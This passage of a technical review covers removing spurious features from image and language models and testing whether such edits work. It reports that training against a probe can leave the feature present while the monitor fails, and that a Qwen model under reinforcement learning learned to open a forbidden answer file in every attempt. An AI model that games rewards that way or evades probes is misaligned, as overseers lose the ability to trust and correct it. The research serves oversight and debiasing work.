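Images with pasted backgrounds can also be used to train the encoder. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted each object onto many random scenes and averaged the resulting CLIP vectors, which keeps the object and blurs the background. They then trained the encoder to map the object on any new scene to that average. A linear classifier on this encoder exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even when bird type and background were perfectly correlated in the classifier's training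 set. When the encoder was trained to match an arbitrary vector for each class instead of the averages, accuracy stayed at 90.2% on synthetic pictures but fell to 11.7% on real ones. The method retrains the whole encoder but doesn't require estimating a background direction. About 50 cut-out objects were enough to nearly match the best result.

### How a feature escapes its monitor

A monitor here is a probe that someone keeps running to check whether a model represents a feature. Training against the direction that a monitor reads can make the monitor fail while the model still represents the feature. Fel and colleagues found that the feature can move to a new direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in the covariance of the activations.

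**A new direction.** When the penalty acted on a fixed direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the background direction gradually moved away from it. A two-layer linear model shows why. Suppose a projection $P$ removes the old direction and training continues. Let $x_s$ be the spurious input, $W_s$ the vector along which the encoder writes it, $w$ the readout's weights and $e$ the error on each example. Gradient descent then changes $W_s$ at the rate

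$$\dot{W}_s = -(P w)\; \mathbb{E}[e\, x_s]$$

Removing the feature makes the errors correlate with it, so the expectation is no longer zero and a new copy of the feature starts to grow at the first step. The copy grows along $Pw$, the direction the readout already uses for the core features, so erasing the copy soon afterwards also removes part of the core features.

Language models behave similarly. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to avoid activations that a probe classified as harmful. A fixed probe stopped working because the activations shifted, while the direction of a continually updated probe rotated by up to about 90 degrees, and the harmful signal remained linearly readable.

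Gradient × Input is a product, so training can lower it either by making the readout stop using the background or by making the encoder stop representing it. With this penalty, the average activations for pictures of each kind of bird with land and water backgrounds moved together until they nearly coincided, whereas they stayed apart with the Gradient penalty. Blocking the gradient through the factor $\langle z, v\rangle$ prevents the penalty from being lowered through the encoder, so only the readout changes.

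The spurious feature does not always disappear completely. In one set of runs with Gradient × Input, the original probe fell to near chance, but new linear and nonlinear probes still reached an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98. Losing the feature does no harm in a bird classifier, but it would in a model that also has to describe the scene.

**Survival in the covariance.** LEACE equalises only the averages, so land and water pictures can still differ in how two coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates $(a, b)$ are $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$ for land and $(1, -1)$ or $(-1, 1)$ for water. Both averages are zero, so a linear probe finds no difference. But the expression

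$$|a + b| - |a - b|$$

equals 2 for every land picture and −2 for every water picture, and four ReLU neurons can compute it.

Fel and colleagues found that background information survived in this way after they applied LEACE at layer 9 of a trainable DINOv2. A nonlinear probe still detected the background with an AUROC above 0.98, although the original linear probe fell to 0.44 and a refitted one reached only 0.59. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again, so the layers after the edit had turned the nonlinear trace back into an ordinary direction. Checking only layer 9 with a linear probe would have missed this.

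### Refreshing the direction

Re-estimating a feature's direction during training corrects for changes in that direction. In the main Waterbirds experiments, Fel and colleagues recomputed $v$ from the same 64 pairs every 100 steps. They also compared refresh intervals using Gradient × Input. With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there. With a refresh every 5,000 steps, the score's dependence on the background increased again between refreshes, and accuracy dropped sharply but temporarily after each one.

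The right interval depends on how fast the feature regrows, which in turn depends on the learning rate and on how much the task loss would fall if the model used the feature again. More frequent is not always better, at least for erasure. In a small residual network with one ReLU block after the edit, Fel and colleagues refitted a projection at different intervals:

- With 20 or more steps between refits, the network rebuilt a linear copy each time. A new projection then lowered accuracy to about 50%, below the 65.2% that the core features alone could give.
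- With 10 or fewer steps between refits, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variance in the feature, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%. Accuracy after a new projection was 80%, close to the maximum of 80.6%, so the network was still using the feature.

The experiment shows that repeated linear erasure can teach a network to use a feature in a form that linear erasure can't remove. This nonlinear copy takes longer to develop because the network has to learn both to strengthen it and to read it. The exact threshold isn't a general rule, since a similar experiment with five random seeds produced the nonlinear copy at an interval of 20 steps.

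### Sycophancy, chest X-rays and forbidden files

Sycophancy is a harder test because the data contains no obvious examples of it. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B on 124,942 pairs of responses, with the preferred response in each pair coming from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. The training made OLMo more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, even though a language model classified fewer than 1% of the responses as sycophantic. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly.

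Gradient × Input, applied at layer 17, kept sycophancy near its level before this training and preserved the gains on six benchmarks. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Lowering the learning rate reduced sycophancy but also made the model learn less, so the penalty did more than weaken the training. Shuffle and Noise did not work here, although they did well on Waterbirds. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe remained perfect.

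The chest X-ray experiment tested whether an automated procedure could find the spurious feature. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest tube and no healthy patient did. A linear classifier trained normally on frozen RAD-DINO vectors reached 33.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 56.0% when trained on balanced data. A language model selected sparse autoencoder features that seemed unrelated to the disease. Penalising the subspace defined by these features matched or exceeded the balanced-data result in several cases.

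The comparison with balanced training is imprecise because each group had only 25 test images, so each image counts for four percentage points. The procedure also relied on tube labels to assemble the 600 balanced images used to estimate the directions and to choose settings on the validation set. The experiment shows that a language model can name a plausible shortcut, but not that the whole process works without knowing the shortcut.

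Mechanistic Shaping can also make the features a model relies on depend on the image. With a frozen DINOv3, a penalty that switched on and off according to sparse autoencoder features made a dog classifier rely on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears otherwise.

The method can also penalise what a model produces rather than what it relies on. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning on number puzzles. The answer was in a file that the prompt told the model not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behaviour, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly.

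The original probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90 when its score affected only the reward. When gradients also flowed through the score into the activations, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57, although a refitted probe still reached at least 0.97. In an experiment on harmful answers, gradients through the probe similarly lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 in 50 updates, and a refitted probe recovered most of the drop.

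### What applies only while weights can change

Features move, disappear or become easier to use nonlinearly because gradient descent changes the weights in response to the constraint, so these failures are not evidence against editing a finished model. A frozen model may already contain a second copy of a feature, but no new copy can form, so an engineer only has to find and remove the existing ones. Projection, INLP and LEACE reached about the same worst-group accuracy as the penalties when Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the readout.

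Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a feature in a frozen model, as the earlier tests of LEACE on frozen image vectors showed. In a small network with random weights, a nonlinear probe could still explain about 95% of the variance in a feature after linear erasure. The trace alone did not let the network use the feature. For the first few hundred steps after an erasure, the trained version's accuracy stayed near the level that the core features alone allow. It recovered only with further training, when the nonlinear block after the edit learned to use the trace. Without such a block, accuracy never recovered.

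Fine-tuning an edited model brings these risks back, because the task loss again rewards using the erased feature. The length of the run matters because, in the linear model, core features that correlate with the spurious one can replace it for a while before the weights gradually return to it. With a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best point undoes about 98% of the increase in loss that the erasure caused, while reliance on the spurious feature returns to 53% of its original level. With no correlation, the same recovery brings reliance back to 86%.

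## Checking that the feature is gone and the task survives

An edit can lower a bias score without removing the spurious feature. The code may have changed the wrong numbers, the replacement value may have damaged the model, or the edit may have changed the answer through a route that the model never otherwise uses. If the score doesn't change, later layers may have compensated for what the edit removed. It makes sense to check the code first, because a mistake there would invalidate every later test.

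### Confirming what the edit removes

In GPT-2 small, the output matrix mixes the results of a layer's 12 heads, which contain 64 numbers each:

$$a = W_O\,[z_1;\, z_2;\, \dots;\, z_{12}]$$

Switching off head 3 means setting $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that instead zeroed a block of 64 numbers in $a$. The matrix has already mixed the heads in $a$, so zeroing the block deletes one twelfth of the coordinates that every head writes to and leaves head 3 active in the rest. The code runs without an error because the vectors before and after the multiplication both have 768 numbers.

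On a word-copying task, Huang used both versions of the code to measure the effect of switching off each of the 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. An engineer using the faulty code would therefore have chosen which heads to edit almost at random. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no head in common.

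Short automated tests can catch this mistake. Huang's tests confirm that the edit zeroes the requested head's 64 numbers before the multiplication and leaves the other heads' numbers unchanged, and that removing the edit restores the original output. Other edits allow similar tests. After a projection, the activation's coordinate along the removed direction should be zero. Patching a component with its own output from the same input should change nothing.

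### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

In Huang's copying task, the model reads four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and must predict the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right, but 0% of simple addition problems. An edit that ruined whatever arithmetic the model can do would leave its addition accuracy at 0% and look harmless. When accuracy is near 100%, an edit can make the model much less confident without changing any answers. In both cases, the log-probability of the correct answer can still change. It averaged −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for copying and −7.44 for addition.

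Accuracy can miss the partial removal of a spurious feature. In one version of the film-review experiment, GPT-2 misclassified every test review that contained a misleading actor's name. An edit that halved the name's influence might have left accuracy on those reviews at zero, but the difference between the logits of the right and wrong labels would show the improvement.

Huang then tested whether the heads chosen with the correct code matter more than others. Huang chose the heads using 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 new ones. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. The table shows the average drop in log-probability in nats, with the range of the middle 90% of the random sets in brackets.

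| Measure | Chosen heads | Random heads | Random heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new copying examples | 0.412 | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) |
| Loss on copying minus loss on addition | 0.139 | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | – |

No random set of either kind matched the chosen heads on copying. But the second row implies that switching off the chosen heads also worsened addition by 0.273 nats, two thirds as much as it worsened copying. The difference between the tasks was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of the random sets had a difference at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 and about 27% of the random sets matched it. The chosen heads may be ones that GPT-2 needs for most text, especially as four of the five are in the first two layers. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492, and no random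 set reached it.

Outperforming edits to random heads therefore doesn't show that an edit is specific to one feature. Showing that requires testing the edit on a second task it shouldn't affect, using a measure that can detect damage there. Accuracy on addition could not have revealed the 0.273-nat loss.

Huang's random sets are cheap because they reuse the effects of heads switched off one at a time. An edit that switches off five heads together needs random sets that are also switched off together, since joint effects can differ greatly from sums. The number of sets also limits the strength of the conclusion. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

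$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With ten random sets, as in Yasser and colleagues' study of CLIP, this cannot fall below 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

### Varying the replacement value

One small study, posted on an online forum, shows how much the replacement value can matter. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word appears for the second time. Zeroing one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Setting the same head to its mean output instead raised the activity by 7%. For a different head and feature, both methods cut the activity by about 30%, so the two methods sometimes agree.

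Zeroing a head also removes the constant part of its output, which may account for the 57%. Mean ablation could also mislead here, because the author averaged the head's output over test sequences that all contained a repeated word. If the head writes the same signal whenever a word repeats, the mean includes that signal and mean ablation leaves it in place. Averaging over text without repeated words would test this. The study covers one layer of one model, and it shows that the two methods can give opposite answers but doesn't settle which was right. Mean ablation on Waterbirds could fail in the same way if the reference set contained only forest scenes.

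*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts all replacement values on one scale. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the feature, and let $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ be a component's activations. Replacing $a(x)$ with the value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two inputs, and −1 sets it to its value on the other input.

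Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a bird on a lake and 3 for the same bird in a forest, so the midpoint is 4. Zeroing the neuron in the lake picture gives a dose of $2 \times 4 / (-2) = -4$, which puts the activation on the forest side of the midpoint, four times as far away as the real forest picture. In the forest picture the dose is +4, which exaggerates the forest by the same factor. The neuron no longer distinguishes the two pictures, but it now signals more forest in both than it did in the real forest picture, and the classifier may start to favour landbirds whatever the background.

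Replacing the activation with an average of 4 would give a dose of 0 for this pair. For a pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the same average gives the first picture a dose of −5, even though its activation moves by only 0.6. A large dose therefore matters less when the pair's activations are close.

Measuring an edit's effect at several doses gives more information than running a single ablation. If the effect appears only at doses well beyond −1, the model may be reacting to a value that never occurs in ordinary use.

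### Compensation by later layers

The size of an effect also depends on how later layers respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a person plays. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, an earlier explanation for such compensation. Dropout switches off random units during training, which could teach a model to cope when some are missing.

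Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If ablating a head removes a contribution of 0.5 to the correct answer's logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens. It sometimes exceeded the contribution removed, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct answer's logit.

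Part of this response involves no other head or neuron. Layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor proportional to its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains. With $S$ and $S'$ as the factors before and after ablation, a head in the last layer of a model with nothing after it changes the logit by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

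If the correct-answer logit is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% rescaling hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide. They advise either holding the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation, which can change the length of the residual stream most.

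Rescaling is a smaller problem for tests of bias that compare two answers. If the margin between two labels is 2 and the head contributes 0.5 of it, removing the head with the same 2% rescaling changes the margin by $0.04 - 0.51 = -0.47$, compared with $-0.5$ without rescaling. Rescaling the final stream multiplies both answers' scores by the same factor, so it can't change which one is higher.

Neurons account for another part of the repair. Some partly cancel a head's signal, as in the earlier CLIP example, and stop doing so once the head is gone. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often do much of the repair in the last MLP block, but which neurons do so varies between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. An engineer therefore can't deal with this repair by freezing one fixed list of neurons.

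*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested whether components like these switch on after damage or are at work all along. The experiment used four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The experiment moved these neurons step by step from their original activations towards those for the opposite statement, and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and directions supported the verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution $E_r$ followed a nearly straight line:

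$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Fifty-two components had a negative slope, which means that they already opposed the main neurons' signal in the undamaged model and opposed it less as it weakened. The other 16 reinforced it. A component that switched on only after damage would have stayed level and then risen. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This linear relationship holds only between doses of 1 and −1, and the experiment covers one task and components chosen because they write words related to truth. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, perhaps because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

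This kind of opposition makes a spurious feature less difficult to remove than a true backup does. Suppose a background head lowers the waterbird margin by 1.5 in a forest, and a later neuron responds to that head by adding 0.5. The background then lowers the margin by 1.0 in total. Setting the head to a constant removes this whole effect, because the neuron's response no longer varies with the background. A backup head that reads the background independently would preserve the bias. The engineer can distinguish the two cases by keeping the edit in place and changing only the background. If the answer still changes, the background is affecting it through another path.

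### Why one null result does not clear a component

A backup can be inactive until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that an inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the undamaged model. When they do, no test of individual components in the undamaged model can distinguish the two, however accurate the test.

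The remedy is to measure each remaining component $u$ twice, once with the main set $S$ intact and once with it removed:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated},\ S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated},\ S \text{ intact})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output when $u$ is ablated. A backup component scores high because its effect grows, while a component that has the same effect in both cases scores zero. The method needs two runs per component for each batch of prompts.

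GPT2-small has three main name movers and eight known backups for the name-completion task. The score ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the undamaged model. Removing three other heads instead, with similar damage, lowered the figure to 40%, so the score depends on which heads are removed and not just on the amount of damage. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the main heads were removed. Holding the backups at their original outputs then lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which confirms that their response had preserved part of the margin.

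The evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score correlated positively with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on several mechanisms, but the correlation averaged only 0.12 across the twelve. In all eight other language models tested, the heads the score selected for a word-repetition task did better than random heads. In only five did they also do better than a stronger control, the model's next most important heads for the task.

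Suppose an engineer ablates a background head and worst-group accuracy stays the same. Before ruling the head out, the engineer can look for components whose effect grew after the ablation and remove those too. If the bias then falls by more than it does when only those components are removed, the head contributes to the bias. If it doesn't, it may still be worth computing the ablation mean over a different reference set and measuring margins instead of accuracy, since the original choice of either could have hidden the effect.

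### Directions that work without being used

A successful edit does not prove that the model itself uses the edited direction to control its output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses directions that control a model's output when patched, although the model does not use them that way. It builds on an illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2023, which needs only two coordinates: one that varies with the input but is ignored by later layers, and one that affects the output but never varies on ordinary inputs.

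Suppose the activation is $(1, 0)$ for water and $(-1, 0)$ for land, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The background has no effect on the answer. Patching either coordinate on its own changes nothing, because later layers ignore the first and the second is always 0. Now patch along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a water picture into a land picture:

$$(-1, 0) + \big\langle (1,0) - (-1,0),\; v \big\rangle\, v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

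The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the output, so $v$ looks like the direction through which the background affects the answer.

Removing such a direction can do harm. Projecting out $v$ turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The second coordinate now differs between water and land, so the edit has made the model rely on the background, which it did not do before. Changing the background after the edit would reveal this.

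According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues considered these patches unfaithful because they exploit a part of the activation that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that this alone doesn't prove there is a problem, since a real feature can also lie partly in such a space. For example, if water and land instead gave $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the background would really vary along the diagonal, even though later layers would still ignore one of the two coordinates. The reply seems right for this case. If we know which part is ignored, we can easily tell this case from the illusion, because patching only the second coordinate works here but not in the illusion.

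Parasite features don't need an ignored or inactive direction. One direction $d$ distinguishes two kinds of input, and another direction $w$ steers the output, but the model doesn't connect them. A method that is free to choose its own coordinates can make the connection itself. If the two directions are at right angles, the patch can take the form

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \langle d,\, h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}\rangle\,(d + \lambda w)$$

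The patch reads the difference along $d$ and also writes it along $w$, multiplied by $\lambda$. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along $d$ relative to the spread within each group, and the activations are not too close to the threshold on $w$. Maps that can only rotate the activations are also vulnerable, under stricter conditions.

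Their experiments used distributed alignment search, which learns new coordinates for the activations and copies one coordinate from one input to another. In the first task, they trained it to impose a rule that English does not have, in which the subject's gender controls the verb's number, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The method still found a coordinate in Pythia-1B that shifted the verb as intended, including on sentences outside its training set.

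The second task looks much more plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do this by storing whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using rotations alone did not produce a coordinate that does this reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates did.

Several results suggest that this coordinate is not the model's own carry variable. The same kind of map could use the carry information to shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% success, although no rule of addition links carrying to adding 7, for example. Accuracy was 98.8% after removing both coordinates, compared with 99.1% for the unedited model and after removing random pairs of coordinates. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could also be this small because other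 components compensated, so the shifts by other numbers are better evidence. These results don't rule out that Llama stores the carry in some other form.

Another check is where ordinary prompts lie along the two coordinates. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay where the model produces singular and plural verbs, respectively. In both parasitic tasks, the two groups lay side by side in a region where patching left the answer unchanged, and the direction separating them was at right angles to the one that changed the answer.

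The risk of inventing a connection is greatest when an optimiser chooses an edit by its effect on the output. The neuron masks that shifted GPT2-medium's pronouns far more than changing the profession did may be an example. A difference of means is less likely to invent a connection, because it uses no information about the output, but it can still pick up a direction that the model doesn't use. Before trusting an optimised edit, an engineer can run the same search on a link that the model can't plausibly have, such as one between gender and verb number. If that search also succeeds, success on the intended feature is poor evidence that the edit found a real connection.

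### Stating the assumptions

Each of these failures breaks an assumption that researchers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that any paper making a causal claim about a model's internals should list the conditions under which its evidence supports that claim. They borrow the practice from econometrics and give examples of what common tests leave open:

| Test | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
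|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The output changes | Whether the effect used a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with SAE features | Behaviour changes | Whether the features are the model's own basic units |
| Distributed alignment search | Patches give the predicted output | Whether the search built a spurious link |
| Probing with ablation | The size of the effect | Whether the feature is spread over other places |

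Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. They also ask authors to number their assumptions, test at least one or say what would refute it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. They also report none among 30 further papers, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, where no such section could appear. The ten papers were chosen deliberately and coded by one person, so they illustrate the omission but don't show how common it is.

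An edit to a bird classifier might be used to claim that four heads carry the model's reliance on the background. This claim assumes that the paired test pictures differ only in their backgrounds, that the reference set does not favour land or water, and that no backup component uses the background. Repeating the edit with a second reference set tests the second assumption, and changing the background after the edit tests the third. If the model's answers still change with the background, the evidence supports only the claim that these heads carry part of the reliance.

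### A short test protocol

Huang's experiment used held-out data, an unrelated task and matched controls. Failures in the CLIP and LEACE experiments are good reasons to also test for other biases and refit a probe after the intervention.

1. **Held-out groups.** Choose the components and settings on one set of examples, and test on another. Report accuracy and average margin for every combination of label and spurious feature. Where paired inputs exist, change only the feature and count how often the answer changes.

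2. **Unrelated tasks.** Pick tasks that the edit should not affect and on which the model scores well above zero and below 100%. Compare log-probabilities as well as accuracy. A loss here suggests that the edit removed something the whole model needs.

3. **Other biases.** Measure neighbouring groups and attributes too, since switching off CLIP's gender heads helped female doctors partly at the expense of nurses. In language models, compare answers of similar length under the same prompt, because length and prompt can both distort a bias score.

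4. **Matched controls.** Apply the same operation to at least 19 random sets with the same number of components in each layer, leaving out the chosen ones. Edit each set as a whole. For an edit that both removes and strengthens components, test the two parts separately.

5. **A refitted probe.** Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, at the edited layer and at later ones, because a feature can survive in a form that the original probe misses. If the goal is to make the feature unreadable, a successful probe means that the edit failed. If the goal is only to stop the model relying on it, the paired inputs from the first step decide the matter.
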